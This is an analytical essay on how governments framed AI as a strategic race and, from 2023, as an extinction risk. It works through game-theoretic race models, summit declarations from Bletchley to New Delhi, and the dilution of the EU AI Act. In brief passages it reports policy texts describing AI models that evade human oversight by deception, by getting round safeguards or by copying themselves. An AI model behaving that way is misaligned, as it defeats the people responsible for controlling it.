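France followed on 29 March 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron announced a strategy in Paris with 1.5 billion euros of public money by 2022. He spoke about danger more readily than the others, telling the American magazine *Wired* that AI would put democracy in question and that he was "dead against" letting machines decide whom to kill. He wanted France and Europe to develop their own AI so that American companies and the Chinese state would not set the rules alone. Macron was still pairing warnings with budgets at the General Assembly in 2026.

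The United States took longer to adopt a strategy. In April 2018 Defense One (2018) noted that China was pursuing plans to lead in AI while Washington had no strategy. In February 2019 Trump signed an executive order that called American leadership in AI "of paramount importance" to the economy and national security. It told agencies to favour AI within their existing research budgets and to remove barriers to its use, but provided no new money. A year later the White House proposed to double civilian AI research spending by 2022. The dangers listed in the 2019 order were harm to privacy and civil liberties, public distrust, and foreign adversaries getting hold of American technology. The order did not treat AI itself as a threat to survival, and Trump still refused to do so in 2026.

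The closest thing to a catastrophe warning in these years was a partly joking speech by Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, who asked the UN General Assembly in September 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed Terminators" sent to cull the human race. He invited delegates to a technology summit in London, which never took place. But in its 2021 national AI strategy, the British government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, probably the plainest such statement in any national strategy of the time.

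Agreements were easy to reach because they required little of governments. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, including Trump, Xi, Putin and Macron, welcomed explicitly non-binding principles under which AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. When leaders began to talk of extinction in 2023, governments had already been describing AI as a contest for six years.

### What a race does to safety

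Scholars objected to the language almost at once. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, drafted ten weeks after Putin's lesson, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that a race would reward developers for cutting corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They thought talk of a race was risky even where no race existed, and asked researchers to describe AI in ways that would encourage collaboration. There was a precedent in 1960, when Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The gap did not exist, but he expanded the American missile force anyway.

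The claim about corner-cutting rests partly on a model by three Oxford researchers. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival succeeds, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

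When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that trims its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, which matters more to the team the greater the enmity. It also makes disaster slightly more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep trimming until the gain and the loss balance, which happens when the safety level equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety.

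The model's surprising result concerns information. These are the chances of disaster that its formulas give when the maximum capability is 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety depends on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because if it were more careful, the runner-up could gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. This gives some support to politicians who say their country must stay well ahead to be careful. It also means that a country that closes the gap makes the leader less careful, even if neither wants that.

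The model simplifies the race by assuming that the teams cannot talk or make agreements and that there is one finish line. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) disputed the single finish line, arguing that AI is more like electricity than a weapon and that countries would run many races at once. A later model of competition between states, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, finds that the state that is behind gambles on unsafe technology when the two are bitter rivals and it is close to catching up, but not when it is far behind. By that reasoning, Russia was less dangerous than Putin's language suggested, because it was far behind.

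Race speeches increase enmity between rivals. A leader who says that the winner will rule the world is telling engineers in his own country and abroad that coming second would be a disaster.

### Why a frightened speech proves little

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or to race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A state that restrains alone gets 0. A state's incentive to race then depends on what it would get by racing alone, which depends on what its leader believes about AI. An ambitious leader thinks winning would be worth 4. A frightened leader thinks an AI built in a hurry would probably escape control, so winning would be worth only 2.

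| The leader's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if ambitious | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if frightened | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average. For the ambitious leader, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is 1 more than restraint however trustworthy the rival is. For the frightened leader, racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1, so restraint is at least as good when 3p ≥ p + 1, or p ≥ 1/2. He will hold back if he thinks the rival is at least as likely to hold back as to race.

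Several recent papers in effect argue that leaders should put 2 in that cell. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring decisive military power should also expect a race for it to risk great-power war and loss of control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing may make sense against a rival who is certain to race, but that a state can influence whether its rival does, which in the game means working to raise p.

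A speech about human extinction should not raise p, the rival's estimate of the chance that we will hold back, if the rival understands that an ambitious leader has at least as much reason to give it as a frightened one. Suppose the rival is frightened and puts p at 0.3. His expected payoff is 0.9 from holding back and 1.3 from racing, so he races. If the speech persuades him to raise p to 0.6, the payoffs become 1.8 and 1.6, so he holds back. Our leader then gets 3 if he is frightened and also holds back, or 4 if he is ambitious and races alone.

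Even sincere fear doesn't make a leader's promise of restraint reliable. A frightened leader who distrusts his rival and has decided to race still wants the rival to hold back, since racing alone gives him a payoff of 2 and a mutual race gives him 1. So he too will say that he intends to hold back. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Each side therefore learns from an agreement only that the other wants it to hold back.

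### Signals that cost something

Either kind of leader can promise restraint without losing anything, so rivals look for acts that only a sincere leader would take. A sacrifice made in advance doesn't identify him, because the ambitious leader would accept any sacrifice that the frightened one would. The ambitious leader gains 3 by fooling his rival, getting 4 instead of 1, while the frightened leader gains only 2 by convincing his. A penalty works better if it falls only on a leader who promises restraint and then races while the other side keeps its word. If the penalty is larger than 1, racing alone is worth less to the ambitious leader than the 3 he gets by keeping his promise.

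*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by the political scientist Kai Quek, sorts costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this scheme to AI. A government can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a pledge to test its models or a vote in an international body. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building test facilities or requiring licences for algorithms. It can accept instalment costs, which continue into the future, such as those of ongoing verification of AI systems or tools that account for the chips in data centres. It can also take on costs that later benefits may reduce, such as investment in models whose workings people can inspect.

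By the arithmetic above, chip accounting should impress a rival more than a test facility, because a bluffing government pays as much for the facility as a sincere one, while accounting would expose the bluff. This is difficult for governments because private companies do most of the AI work. CSET points out that a company's motives may differ from those of its home state, and that foreign officials may misread who is sending which signal.

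Tying one's hands relies on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public pledge. The political scientist James Fearon developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how leaders in a crisis make their threats believable. Audience costs may be weak in the case of AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. The gains might also be so large that an aggressive government would accept the political damage and wait for a chance to break its promise. A promise also doesn't bind the next president, who may have different goals.

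They still think that even partial reassurance might keep a rival from doing something desperate, because he is unlikely to be sure that a decisive AI weapon is possible or that Washington would use it. They prefer measures that make the act he fears harder to carry out, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the published specifications that govern how AI models behave, and building limits on certain capabilities into the hardware. The hardware limits are hard to build, but a government that adopted them would be giving something up, which no leader did from 2017 to 2022.

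### When a warning tempts the rival

A warning of AI catastrophe carries two messages. Saying that AI could escape human control implies that the payoff from racing alone is 2. Saying that AI could kill everyone also implies that it is enormously powerful, and a listener who trusts his own engineers to control it may conclude that the payoff is 4. Putin expressed both messages in a few sentences, and people remembered the one about power.

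*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but might feel forced to if the American story of a race takes hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a harsher view, that the story began as "a fiction" promoted almost entirely in the West, often by people who profit from it, and that the real race is between American companies. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar worry from a group of British essayists, who think the accuracy of the race framing may matter less than its power to bring about a race.

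China's 2017 plan only partly fits the idea of an AI race. It never mentions superintelligence, and its targets concern industry and research. But it also aims to "seize the initiative" in an international competition and lead the world by a fixed date, which makes China a participant in the race.

China's government could see that AI was powerful without being told by a foreign president. In May 2017, two months before its plan appeared, AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. According to a study that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers took the program as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it.

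## Extinction risk enters summit diplomacy, 2023

National leaders began to talk about extinction from AI in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to voters and experts had published a short warning that politicians could quote. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released the warning, a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, though no leader of Meta did (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia.

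The statement gave no probability or date and proposed no policy, so people could sign it whether they wanted strict licensing of AI or none at all. The lack of detail also made it easy for politicians to quote.

Some leaders were already hearing the message in person. In early May Joe Biden told the heads of AI companies that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Fox News. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. On 1 June, two days after the statement came out, Biden told graduating cadets at the US Air Force Academy that he had met eight leading AI scientists and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". He did not mention the statement.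 According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, he then turned immediately to the new B-21 bomber and America's dominance in air and space.

Politicians quoted the sentence itself in speeches that autumn. Ursula von der Leyen quoted it to the European Parliament on 13 September, British deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, and Sunak in London on 26 October. All three said hundreds of experts had signed it.

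### Four speeches compared

| Speaker and date | Audience | Gravest danger named | Promised or praised in the same speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, 13 September | European Parliament | Extinction, in the experts' words | Access to EU supercomputers for AI start-ups |
| Netanyahu, 22 September | UN General Assembly | Machines that control humans | Israel's place among the few nations leading AI |
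| Sunak, 26 October | Royal Society, London | Complete loss of control, and extinction in the experts' words | Almost £1 billion for a supercomputer |
| Biden, 30 October | Guests at the White House | Chemical, biological or nuclear risks | American leadership in AI innovation |

Von der Leyen (2023) quoted the statement to argue that the parliament should adopt the AI Act, the EU's proposed AI law, as soon as possible. She also wanted a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. In the same passage she announced that the EU would open its high-performance computers to start-ups to train their models. She did not discuss whether more training might add to the danger described in the statement.

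Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave the last six minutes of his UN speech to AI, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency, and repeated arguments from a conversation that week with Elon Musk, who had launched an AI company in July. Netanyahu listed lost jobs, crime, hacking and AI-driven wars, then warned of an "even greater threat", that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". He asked the leading nations to deal with these dangers together, even as they competed. He then spoke at length about longer lives, clean energy and the end of scarcity. The Digital Watch Observatory's *Imagine world of AI* takes its title from that passage and prints the AI section of the speech in full. Netanyahu proposed no limits on AI for Israel or anyone else. Hamas attacked Israel fifteen days later, and the war makes it impossible to know what his government would otherwise have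 done about AI.

In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak was more careful than Netanyahu about probability. He warned first that AI might help people make chemical or biological weapons, then that terrorists and criminals might use it, and last that humans might lose control of it "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He said that some experts thought this would never happen and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet, but argued that leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious.

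In his remarks on 30 October, Biden talked about deep fakes, fraud, discrimination and hackers, and concluded that AI "must be governed". He did not mention extinction or loss of control, according to the official transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). Yet he took the strongest action of the four. He used the Defense Production Act, a law that presidents use in wartime and other emergencies, to order companies to tell the government about their most powerful systems and share the results of safety tests.

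Biden said in his speech that companies would have to prove their systems safe before anyone could use them, but the order only required them to report to the government and gave officials no power to block a release. The reporting rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, probably more than any existing model had needed. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception, so Biden's officials had considered that danger, though he left it out of his speech. He also promised to keep America ahead and defended his restrictions on the sale of advanced chips, which his government had tightened against China on 17 October. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Glover, *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*).

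The severity of a leader's warning was therefore a poor guide to his government's actions. Netanyahu described machines ruling people and asked for cooperation in general terms. Biden talked about scams, but he placed a legal duty on some of his country's richest companies.

### The UN General Debate

National leaders and ministers speak at the UN's General Debate every September, and their speeches roughly show what governments care about, or want others to think they care about. AI came up in 39 of the 2023 speeches, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023), up from two in 2017, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The United Nations recorded 136 heads of state and government and 40 ministers among the 2023 speakers, so a little over one speech in five mentioned AI. Most did so briefly. All digital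 subjects took up about 2.5 per cent of the words, and UN News' *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* found that the main themes were climate, development and peace.

Far fewer speakers mentioned extinction or loss of control. Of the 25 speeches whose AI passages have been transcribed, twelve are by national leaders, and only Netanyahu's clearly warns of catastrophe. Two others are borderline. Quartz quoted Biden as wanting to "govern this technology — not the other way around, having it govern us", which may have been just a neat phrase. Prince Albert II of Monaco listed AI among the world's existential threats but went on to discuss cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Somalia's prime minister, Hamza Abdi Barre, spoke of "new and terrifying threats" without naming any. Fuller transcripts of the remaining speeches might add one or two names, but national leaders rarely spoke of extinction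 in 2023, even though such talk became famous that year.

Most of the twelve worried about harms that voters could already see. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, described schoolboys who had used AI to make pornographic images of a classmate. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, feared that machines would replace human intellect, with devastating effects on jobs, and Mia Mottley of Barbados was concerned about fake news.

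Malta's prime minister, Robert Abela, dismissed the idea of a machine takeover. He blamed "deluded media headlines" for spreading fear and said that leaders should put AI to good use rather than treat it as "a coming catastrophe". He was proud of six Maltese pilot projects in areas such as health care and traffic management. Despite rejecting talk of catastrophe, he called for global action to make AI "a global good", according to the United Nations' summary of his speech.

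Dowden, who as a deputy prime minister is not a national leader as defined here, gave the fullest account of the danger. According to the United Nations text of his speech, he told the delegates that "we simply do not know the bounds of possibilities". He said that AI could cause harm through misuse, through accidents or because its aims did not match human ones, and told those who found this sensational to consider the experts' statement. But he also said that nobody could stop AI's advance, since "the starting gun has been fired on a globally competitive race". Britain was thus treating extinction as a serious risk and the race as inevitable. If every government thinks this way, none will try to slow the approach of the danger they are all preparing for.

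### How Britain assembled the Bletchley summit

Sunak's government had announced in June that it would hold the first global summit on AI safety. It chose Bletchley Park, the country house where the computing pioneer Alan Turing and other British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summit concentrated on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but Russia did not. Most governments sent ministers, and Meloni was the only head of government from the G7 group of rich democracies to join Sunak. Biden sent his vice-president, Kamala Harris.

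The organisers' decision to invite China drew opposition. Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to withdraw the invitation. In his October speech, Sunak acknowledged that some people wanted China kept out, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to involve all the leading AI powers.

China's reasons for accepting are less certain. Its vice-president, Han Zheng, had told the General Assembly in September that the UN should be the main channel for AI rules, and in October Beijing published its own governance initiative. By attending, China could influence the wording of a Western-led text without giving up either position or anything in its AI programme. China and the United States signed the same declaration two weeks after Washington tightened its chip restrictions.

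### What the governments agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the first warning of AI catastrophe that both the United States and China endorsed. The governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most powerful models, but did not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". They traced the danger partly to misuse and partly to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that models might not do what people want.

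The declaration does not bind the governments that signed it. They "affirm", "recognise" and "encourage", and they "resolve" to understand the risks and "as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" together occur five times. Each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances, and the text commends a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. It sets no deadline beyond an expectation of meeting again in 2024, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. No government had to change its national AI programme to sign. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that some outside observers wanted the text to be more specific.

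The next day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went further and backed a plan for testing new models together with the leading AI companies. British officials presented this as an agreement to test the next generation of models before release, but the detailed terms were looser. The companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation" of their next models, and the countries would develop their own testing "depending on their circumstances". Companies faced no penalty for refusing, and the participants did not agree on what would happen if a model failed.

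The participants discussed stronger measures but put them off to later summits. One was to presume a powerful model dangerous until its makers had shown otherwise, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before release. Others were testing models during training, making the companies' voluntary promises legally binding, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. These proposals were much closer to what the expert statement seemed to call for, and each would have imposed a burden on someone.

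The institutions proved more substantial than the promises. Britain turned its AI taskforce into an AI Safety Institute to test models and study their dangers, and the United States announced its own institute during the summit. Governments also agreed to support a scientific report led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Setting up a testing institute is weak evidence that a government is willing to slow down, but governments could hardly agree on limits for AI until some of their officials knew how to examine it.

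### Britain's bid for leadership

Britain's conduct fits the idea that leaders warn of catastrophe to gain status. In his October speech Sunak promised the world's first AI Safety Institute "right here in the UK", the first global summit on the subject and the first international statement about the risks. On 9 November his ministers told Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety", according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Sunak also said openly that a reputation for safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment.

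Other leaders also wanted to host. At the General Assembly, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, had offered to host any future international AI agency, and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had promised a global AI forum.

Sunak also committed far more money to computing than to AI safety. He had put £100 million into the AI taskforce, which he said was more than any other country had spent on safety. He was putting almost £1 billion, nearly ten times as much, into a supercomputer and £2.5 billion into quantum computers, which might one day far outperform ordinary ones. Safety researchers need computing power too, and he promised them a share, but he presented the supercomputer as a way for entrepreneurs to build and expand AI businesses.

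His refusal to "rush to regulate" is harder to reconcile with his warning. He asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. But that lack of understanding was also his reason for taking the danger seriously, so he was using the same uncertainty to justify both acting on the danger and delaying legislation. He could have answered that testing must come first because it would show which laws were needed. But he also said companies should not mark their own homework, and without a law, outside testers could examine only what the companies chose to share.

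Status alone does not explain Sunak's conduct. He took criticism at home for inviting China, and leaving it out would have been easier for a leader who wanted only applause. He also proposed that participating countries nominate the scientific panel's members, which gave up some of Britain's influence over its findings. Gill and Shepley (2023) of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, accepted the international effort but thought the government should give far more attention to preparing Britain for AI. On balance, Sunak behaved like someone who took the risk seriously enough to study it, enjoyed leading the effort, and was unwilling to burden the companies he hoped to attract.

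### Did industry supply the warning?

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that leaders took up the risk the AI industry preferred to discuss. Tobacco companies used to defend themselves by asking for more evidence of present harm, whereas AI companies, in his account, talked about future catastrophe, which made discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggested that only the makers of these systems could control them. His main example is von der Leyen, who quoted the extinction statement, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted, and later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

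Several facts support him. The heads of three leading companies signed the statement, and all three had met Sunak six days before it appeared. Netanyahu had rehearsed his argument with Musk. Bletchley resulted in voluntary testing and no new law, which suited the companies. Sunak said leaders had to act because "so many of the biggest developers" were warning of these risks.

But his example is weaker than it looks, because von der Leyen's first request after quoting the statement was for a binding law, and she presented voluntary commitments as something for companies to adopt before that law took effect. Her later actions on the AI Act may show that she changed her mind or gave way to pressure, but not what she intended in September 2023. The industry was also divided about the danger, since Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. Nor did fear of the future keep leaders from addressing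 present harms. Biden's order covered both, and participants at Bletchley wanted governments to tackle current harms as urgently as the dangers of frontier AI. In London on the first day of the summit, Harris argued that someone who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat.

The warning is also much older than the companies. Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would one day take control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of international law, cites the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned of the danger in 2014, and the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The British government mentioned the risk in its national AI strategy the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hinton had left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers, and Bengio was a university professor. Martin Hellman,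 another signatory, had won computing's highest award for cryptography and had campaigned against nuclear war for decades.

This answers the charge that industry invented the danger, but it doesn't explain why leaders ignored the scientists for so long and listened in 2023. A White House report of October 2016 had described the possibility that superintelligent machines would leave people powerless or extinct, but advised that it should have little influence on current policy. Two things had changed by the autumn of 2023. Millions of people had used ChatGPT, which the Digital Watch Observatory considers the main reason AI appeared in so many UN speeches, and the executives who were building such systems had signed the warning. Their signatures made it news, as the *New York Times* headline about "industry leaders" suggests. The scientists probably supplied the argument and the companies much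 of its political weight. That gave leaders a reason to take the danger seriously, but it also gave them the executives as advisers, who had billions of dollars at stake in the remedy.

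## From safety summits to investment summits, 2024 to early 2026

Four politicians gave the best-known AI speeches of autumn 2023. Rishi Sunak lost the British election of July 2024, Joe Biden's term ended in January 2025, and Benjamin Netanyahu was running a war. Ursula von der Leyen kept her post, so she offers the best evidence of how one person's message changed. Meanwhile, governments held three more AI summits, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The list of signatories grew, the warnings in the texts faded, and investment pledges became the main news.

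### What governments signed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The sums for Paris and New Delhi are pledges, mostly of private money over several years, and some may overlap.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
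| United States and China | Only the United States | Only China | Both |
| Danger to human control | AI that evades human oversight (ministers' text) | None named | None named |
| Money announced | £8.5 million in British safety grants | €109 billion for France, €200 billion for the EU | $200 billion or more for India |

The Seoul summit produced the most precise language on loss of control. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers recognised that a model might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies and scientists to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. But the presidents and prime ministers signed a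 separate, blander declaration that mentioned only a "broad range of risks".

The Seoul summit also led to some practical commitments. Leaders agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network that would share information about models and "AI harms and safety incidents", according to the UK government. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish their own risk thresholds. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, though no government could penalise them for breaking these promises.

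Nine months later in Paris, the signatories proposed no thresholds. Their statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) commended Bletchley and Seoul in one sentence and "noted" the companies' voluntary commitments. The only specific danger the governments promised to keep addressing was AI's threat to "information integrity", meaning the spread of false or misleading material. They gave more space to energy, jobs and access to AI for poorer countries. Experts had not withdrawn their warnings, and less than two weeks earlier Yoshua Bengio's team had published the International AI Safety Report, which included a section on loss of control.

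The declaration from the New Delhi summit, as reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk" or "safety". In it, governments mostly "take note" of platforms and guidelines that they need not use. The United States, China, Russia, Iran and Ukraine all endorsed it. Sources differ on the total number of endorsers. The embassy's text lists 89, The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), on the Indian government information site Vikaspedia, gives 91.

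India had a fair reason to change the subject. Most of the countries it invited will never build a frontier model, and their governments care more about whether their farmers and hospitals can use one. The Week described the summit as broadening the focus from guardrails to development. But the summits were the only regular meetings where the American and Chinese governments had discussed catastrophic risk with other governments.

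*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the investment tied to the summit at $200 billion. *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (NewsX, 2026) reported that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone.

### Macron's €109 billion

Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to promote France to investors. The night before it opened, he went on television to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, which he called France's equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project, according to Piquard's *Le Monde* article *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés*. The comparison holds per head, at roughly $1,600 for each French resident and $1,500 for each American. Most of the money was for data centres, and the United Arab Emirates was to provide between €30 billion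 and €50 billion of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025).

The French state, for its part, promised investors speed. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) offered them 35 sites, plentiful nuclear electricity and quick permits. He said "We are back in the race now" and promised to handle data centres as France had handled the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, with one person in charge and a fixed timetable. He finished with "Let's rush". The dangers he mentioned were to copyright, human creativity and children. He left "smart regulation" for the next day, when he would address heads of state and government.

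The next day he spoke more about danger, though not about catastrophe. He rejected "any subjugation" by the technology and called for protection from cyber threats and fake information, according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). His closing messages were rapid acceleration, trust and international governance, in that order, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emmanuel Macron at Paris AI summit*. His emphasis changed with the audience, but he told both audiences that France meant to accelerate. The background was that Europe risked falling behind the United States and China, according to Hallam's *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI* (2025).

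### Britain after Sunak

Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor, set out his policy on 13 January 2025 in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025). He acknowledged that experts were warning about safety, praised the previous government for founding the AI Safety Institute, and promised to build on it. Then he said the state shouldn't "just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market", because AI was "the global race of our lives". He promised faster planning permission and grid connections for data centres, and announced £14 billion of private investment in them. According to the official response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the state would expand its own computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030.

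On regulation Starmer sounded like Sunak, promising to "test and understand AI before we regulate it". His government had said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. In August 2024 his ministers cancelled a supercomputer that Sunak had promised for Edinburgh, arguing that Sunak had never set aside the money. They revived the project in June 2025.

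The tone changed even though the main adviser stayed the same. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit. Starmer asked him to write the Action Plan and then brought him into Downing Street to help carry it out.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would study. It omitted loss of control, although Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, criticised the Security Institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's scientists as a turn towards military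 uses of AI in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025).

Kyle's promise seems to have held. Ten days later he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing AI (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In July the institute started a £15 million fund for research on aligning AI with human intent. British officials were still studying loss of control after the country's leaders had largely stopped talking about it, so a government's speeches can understate its concern as well as exaggerate it.

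Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is harder to explain. Britain and the United States were the two major countries that did not sign, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. A British government spokesman said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. That was fair, but a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which offered even less on both. Britain took the same position as the United States both times, so its government probably cared a good deal about staying close to the Americans, although no minister gave that as the reason.

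### The European Union and its AI Act

In 2023, von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to urge the European Parliament to pass the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. In Paris, she said that some people expected models close to human reasoning within a year (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). In 2023 she might have treated that forecast as a reason for caution, but in Paris she concluded that Europe should accelerate because global leadership was "still up for grabs".

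She announced InvestAI, which would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had already pledged. Some of the money would pay for "gigafactories", huge computing centres for training very large models. She defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people, and promised to cut red tape.

The European Commission followed up by proposing, on 19 November 2025, to amend the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents the member governments, approved it on 29 June.

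The amendments delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI, which covers uses such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and policing. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. These are sixteen months and a year later than planned, respectively. Negotiators said companies needed technical standards that were not ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The Council also presented the change as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Legislators tightened the law in one respect, banning AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

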